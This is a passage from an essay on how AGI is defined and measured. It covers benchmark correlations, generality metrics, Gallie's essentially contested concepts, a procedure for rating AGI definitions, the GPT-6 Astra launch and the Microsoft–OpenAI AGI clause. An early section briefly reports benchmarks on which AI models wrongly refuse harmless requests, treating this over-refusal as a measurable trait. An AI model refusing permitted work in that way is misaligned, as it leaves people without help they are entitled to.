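None of this disproves the third premise, but it means nobody can take it for granted. Researchers could test the premise by using a model's existing scores to predict how the model will do on a new kind of task, and publishing the prediction before anyone runs the test. If such predictions were usually right for many kinds of task, there would be good reason to trust them for the next one.

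### Do different tests measure one thing?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares the rankings of 53 AI models and finds that tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge mostly rank them similarly. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, the two kinds of test should have ranked the models differently.

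The method can tell abilities apart when they are negatively correlated. Some tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

The agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests could support the idea of a single general ability, as could the common factor that Krakauer found in other benchmarks, but both have other possible causes. A larger model with better training may improve at reasoning and knowledge for separate reasons.

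The way a test is scored also affects how it ranks models, so two tests can agree partly because they use the same format. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which an AI judge marks free-form answers.

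Nguyen doubts that "intelligence" names a single property. In 2023, researchers who had studied GPT-4 described it as an early version of AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that current systems are not even as smart as a cat. Nguyen suggests that people who disagree in this way are often judging different things, such as breadth of performance and ability to plan, and would disagree less if each of these things had its own word. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* comment, likewise calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

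These objections weaken the fourth premise but don't defeat it, since the correlations could reflect either one general ability or several that improve together. But the argument doesn't need this premise. The winner of a decathlon is an excellent all-round athlete whether or not running, jumping and throwing draw on a single athletic ability. Likewise, Chen and his co-authors can call a system generally intelligent because it is good at many different things, as long as each test in their cascade is sound.

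### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop looking for intelligence behind the scores and measure generality directly. They distinguish three assumptions that often go together: that a system should do well at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent them, and that a real underlying property called intelligence explains success. They want to keep only the first. Their basic measure of a model's generality is its average score across the tasks it might face:

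$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Suppose a model's generality is its average score across tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, weighted by how often each task comes up. Take an assistant that scores 0.9 on emails, 0.8 on spreadsheets and 0.3 on planning. If half of its tasks are emails, 30% are spreadsheets and 20% are planning, its generality is 0.75. If 60% of its tasks are planning and the rest are split equally between emails and spreadsheets, its generality is 0.52.

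Dhar and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that generality does not need the other two assumptions. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it plays them well. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity can satisfy the conflicting demands of the three sports. The comparison is unfair because only the first engineer is described as training a robot for polo. The third engineer fails because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the demands conflict, which is the point in dispute.

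There is evidence that models' scores on the ARC puzzles do not track their scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. This shows that the two measure different things, but not which is the better guide to ability. People may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average hides a lot. Two models can have the same average when one fails only the easiest tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They therefore plot a model's success rate $\psi(h)$ against the difficulty $h$ of the tasks, and define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by the spread $S$ of this curve around its mean difficulty $\bar{h}$:

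$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

The measure is meant to reward a model that reliably solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. But the formula also penalises a model for solving harder tasks. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it has an $S^2$ of 1/12. A model that does the same up to difficulty 4 has an $S^2$ of 64/12, so its generality is only an eighth as high, even though it can do everything the first model can and more. The measure would need to account for a model's overall level before anyone could use it to compare systems.

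The basic idea of measuring breadth still holds despite this problem. It removes the need for the fourth premise, and it avoids most of the dispute about whether a machine really thinks, because only the results count. Dhar and colleagues also show that testing more tasks reduces the error in the estimate, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, so 100 tasks would give about a tenth of the error of one. This holds only if researchers draw the tasks independently from $Q$. Nobody knows what $Q$ is for general intelligence, and testing a thousand tasks chosen for convenience would not reveal it.

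## Should AGI be defined by a benchmark at all?

Measuring generality with an average requires deciding how much each task counts. A hospital and a film studio would reasonably weight the same tasks differently. Some critics conclude that disagreements about AGI are mostly about what people value and what they want to use the term for. If so, better tests will not settle these disagreements, because people will disagree about which test to use.

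### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described disputes of this kind in 1956. He argued that competent speakers will always disagree about how to apply some concepts, which he called "essentially contested", even when nobody is confused and everybody knows the facts. One of his examples was democracy. Two people can agree about how a country runs its elections and shares out its wealth, and still disagree about whether it is democratic, because one cares more about voting and the other about equality.

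He set several conditions. The word must express approval, and the thing it praises must have several parts that people can rank differently. Its meaning must stay open to revision as circumstances change. People who disagree about the word must know that others use it differently, and they must trace their own use back to an example they all accept. Without a shared example, they may be talking about different things, as when one person uses "bank" to mean a financial institution and another uses it to mean the side of a river.

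*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies Gallie's idea to AGI and finds that several of the conditions hold. "Intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, the concept has many parts, and rival camps know that others dispute their use of the term. The paper leaves open whether the camps share an example. It claims only that nobody should expect more evidence about AI capabilities to settle the argument by itself.

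The paper understates the importance of the missing condition. An economist who uses "AGI" for a machine that transforms the labour market and a psychologist who uses it for a machine with a human range of abilities could adopt two words and stop arguing. Their problem is ambiguity, which a clear definition can fix. Only people who want the word itself, perhaps because it attracts investors or alarms regulators, would keep arguing. That probably describes AI companies and their critics better than it describes most researchers.

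People can set a fixed threshold for a concept even when they disagree about what it means. They disagree about when a child becomes mature, but a country can still set the voting age at 18, and the rule works even though nobody thinks people become mature on their 18th birthday. A benchmark could set a similar threshold for AGI. But unlike legislators, who answer to the public, many of the people who define AGI work for companies that gain or lose by the result.

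### Rating the definition first

Aguilera Briones therefore proposes a procedure for examining definitions instead of adding another. The user takes a definition that someone else has put forward and rates it high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Does it come with a test whose result other people could reproduce?
2. Does it require breadth, either across fields fixed in advance or in conditions the system was not prepared for?
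3. Does it state whether the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts?
4. Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which people?
5. Does a result keep its meaning over time, even after someone revises the rule?

The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who declares that a system has passed, who can check or challenge that decision, and who may change the rule. The user does not rate this second part, because a company with a financial interest can still write a good definition. The user never adds the ratings together.

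GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the procedure. Suppose one person follows Chollet in defining intelligence as efficient learning, and treats human-level play on ARC-AGI-3 as sufficient for AGI, which ARC Prize does not. Another follows OpenAI's Charter and uses the Remote Labor Index as a sample of economically valuable work. The first person would conclude that Astra is an AGI, because with its developer's adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The second would conclude that it is not, because it matched professionals on about 21% of the index's projects.

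The ratings below are the ones Aguilera Briones gave the two definitions, using the earlier ARC-AGI-2 as the test for the first.

| | Efficient learning, tested by ARC-AGI | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible test | High | Partial |
| Breadth | High | Partial |
| Clear about setting its own goals | Partial | Partial |
| Clear comparison | High | Partial |
| Stable over time | Partial | Partial |
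| Verdict on Astra | AGI | Not AGI |

The Charter loses marks mainly because it does not specify which occupations count, or how good and how cheap the machine's work has to be. The ARC definition gets only a partial rating for stability because a score on one version cannot be compared with a score on the next. Its high rating for a reproducible test now looks generous, since Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

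The second part of the procedure also favours ARC. A nonprofit foundation maintains the puzzles, explains its revisions in public and lets anyone enter its competition, although it controls the design of the tasks. OpenAI wrote the Charter and can revise it privately. The company has reason to announce AGI when it is raising money and to deny it when regulators are watching, and the Charter names nobody to decide whether AGI has been achieved.

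None of this proves that Astra is an AGI. An employer who wants to know whether Astra can take over a job should still prefer the Charter's question, even though it is badly worded. Through the procedure, the two people can see that they are choosing between learning and work, and that they can stop arguing about Astra's scores. Aguilera Briones wants a publicly accountable institution to make that choice openly.

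The paper's example is the claim that AI systems were already AGIs by 2025 because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors also compared AI with a well-educated adult, but they required the whole range of abilities, and GPT-5 scored 57%. People who repeat the claim use the same comparison without that requirement. The ARC puzzles did not support the claim at the time either. Astra has since reached human parity on an ARC test, and people are still arguing, as Aguilera Briones predicted they would.

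The procedure has had little testing. One person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and assigned the ratings, and according to the paper, nobody knows whether a second rater would agree. The results are also less unfavorable to benchmarks than they may seem, since the two highest-rated definitions, Chollet's and the one behind the AGI Score, are the only two that come with detailed tests.

### Values inside the definition

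Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that a neutral definition is hard to write because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another thick concept. A doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body but also relies on a view of which conditions are bad to have.

They find such judgments throughout the definitions of AGI. Measuring AGI by economic value treats unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, as less important. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's head of AI, proposed an even narrower test, in which a system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI without explaining why, although such tasks are no harder to define than mental ones. That omission ranks thinking above manual skill and may influence which machines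 people build.

Morris and colleagues set out to provide only a common vocabulary, but they also wanted their benchmark to include things people value that are hard to put a price on, even if that made the tasks harder to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to presenting such choices as technical, not to this choice itself, because presenting them that way leaves engineers and companies to make political decisions that other people could reasonably dispute.

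This is a good argument against treating any benchmark as neutral, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are arbitrary. Doctors disagree about what health is but still measure blood pressure. Once people decide that a machine should be able to care for a frail person at home, whether it can is a factual question that a test can answer.

In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of co-authors went further in a position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argued that the term creates an illusion of consensus because people who use it assume they share a goal. They also described a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit, and a "generality debt", which builds up when researchers promise a general system but put off deciding what it is for. They wanted researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several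 at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

A defender of AGI as a goal could reply that generality has turned out to be useful. Developers trained language models on many kinds of text, and the same models learned to write software and prove theorems. Researchers pursuing separate, specific goals might have missed this. The reply supports building general systems, but it does not require agreement on when a system becomes an AGI.

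### Name the definition every time

The mildest alternative is to keep the word and always attach a definition. This takes almost no effort, and the launch of Astra shows how it could help. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. The article gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is much vaguer than the Charter's.

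If Brockman had been using the Charter's definition, reporters could have asked for evidence about Astra's ability to do work. OpenAI has its own benchmark for that, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but a GDPval score would have been the most relevant number for judging the claim.

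People who want a single standard can reply that companies will name whichever definition they already meet. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions political instruments, because each one draws attention to certain abilities and lends legitimacy to the company's business. Headlines will also leave out which definition was used. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition, so legislators will have to pick one. Naming the definition makes a claim easier to check, but it does not create a common standard.

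### Replace AGI with separate goals

Others would drop the term AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the rapid changes in their brains also make them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a single goal of general intelligence hides trade-offs between abilities that separate goals would reveal.

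Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has partly taken this route. He called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and he and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a goal of building an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But The Decoder reports that they intend to define what counts as one when the time comes. Renaming the goal doesn't help if the company can still decide afterwards whether it has succeeded.

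OpenAI's safety rules show how a goal separate from AGI can work better, because the company can apply them without first deciding whether a model is an AGI. Under these rules, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for more safety tests after finding that it could reach this threshold, and kept its strongest cyber abilities from most users.

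The best reply is that separate thresholds warn only of dangers someone has thought of in advance. A broad score that rises quickly could warn people that AI is about to become capable of things no threshold covers. Morris and colleagues wanted a shared scale partly for this reason, to help people assess risks as well as compare models.

Early warning does not require a definition of AGI, however. Aguilera Briones observes that a test meant to prompt early precautions can tolerate false alarms, while a test meant to settle a public claim cannot. A single threshold for both purposes would be either too high to give a good warning or too low to justify a public verdict.

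### Let more people choose

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for democratic and participatory ways of deciding which forms of machine intelligence are worth building. Aguilera Briones makes a similar case for countries that import their AI. The 19 countries in a Latin American index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI but produce about 6.6% of global economic output. If their governments adopt a foreign measure of AI progress, they may spend scarce public money on closing a gap that someone else defined.

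Aguilera Briones does not expect every country to write its own benchmarks. A government could adopt a shared one but employ people who can examine it, document where it fails local needs and refuse particular revisions. That is much cheaper than building large models.

Supporters of a single standard can answer that shared tests let countries compare results and spare small states the cost of maintaining their own. Aguilera Briones accepts this and objects only to adopting a standard that nobody in the country can question. A harder problem is that public control can also fail. A ministry might choose tasks that favor a national company, which Aguilera Briones warns against.

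A public vote is a good way to decide whether home care matters more than film editing, but not whether 50 test cases are enough to measure either. It would be sensible to let a wide group choose the tasks and their weights, and have specialists build the test and check it for leaks. This process would be slow, and the leading systems might master the tasks before a public body agreed on them.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

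For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had to treat AGI as something with a definite arrival date. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would stop at AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been reached. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

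In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement that neither company had published. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as added to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

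The profit test makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of intelligence, since a cigarette company can earn $100 billion and a brilliant machine can lose money. The early investors had agreed to a limit on their returns, and the test protected their chance of reaching it. But the reported wording refers to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so lawyers could have argued over forecasts long before any profits were made.

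The companies changed the terms twice more:

| Date | Who recognises AGI | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing in the published terms |

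Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first (Microsoft, 2025). Its access to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever was earlier. Microsoft now had less to lose from AGI, but it still had a reason to prefer late verification. Verification would end its share of OpenAI's revenue, and because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, it would recover only about 27 cents of each dollar it lost.

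In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Both had changed by 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) published the terms now in force. These give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and require OpenAI to pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement does not explain the change or mention the panel.

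Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who reproduces the remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel with Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake, and Brockman would presumably have answered more carefully.

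### Would a benchmark have served them better?

A published benchmark would have had clear advantages over the earlier arrangements because Microsoft and OpenAI could both have followed the scores, outsiders could have checked them, and OpenAI could not have declared AGI whenever it liked. The expert panel was fairer than leaving the decision to OpenAI, but neither company published the definition the experts were supposed to apply.

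The difficulty would have been choosing the benchmark. Suppose that in October 2025 the companies had agreed that AGI would arrive when an AI matched professionals on more than half of a set of valuable tasks. With GDPval as the test, that condition could have been met by February 2026, when the best system matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks. It would not have been met on the Remote Labor Index by the end of November, when the best published score was 41.3%. The companies would therefore have had strong reasons to insist on different tests.

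They would also have had to agree on a harness, a budget and a rule about training on similar tasks. Researchers argued for weeks about the harness for ARC-AGI-3 when little more than prestige was at stake. With billions of dollars involved, the company that gained from a pass would tune its models to the test, while the other would challenge every detail to get a fail. Fletcher and Khan argue that a contractual threshold can also reward delay and vagueness. A developer that was better off under the terms that applied before AGI could decline to take the test.

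Third parties can also have an interest in the answer. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and its immediate successors were already a form of AGI. A benchmark would have made that claim easier to test, but only if the court accepted one that Musk had never agreed to.

The April 2026 terms avoid these problems by using dates and a cap on payments. The arrival of 2032 is unambiguous, and neither company can hasten or delay it. The drawback of a fixed date is that if OpenAI builds something far more powerful before then, Microsoft will have a licence to it whether or not that suits OpenAI's mission. The original clause was meant to prevent that outcome. Companies that still wanted such protection could agree that a high score on several private tests would require an expert panel to meet and decide what the score meant.
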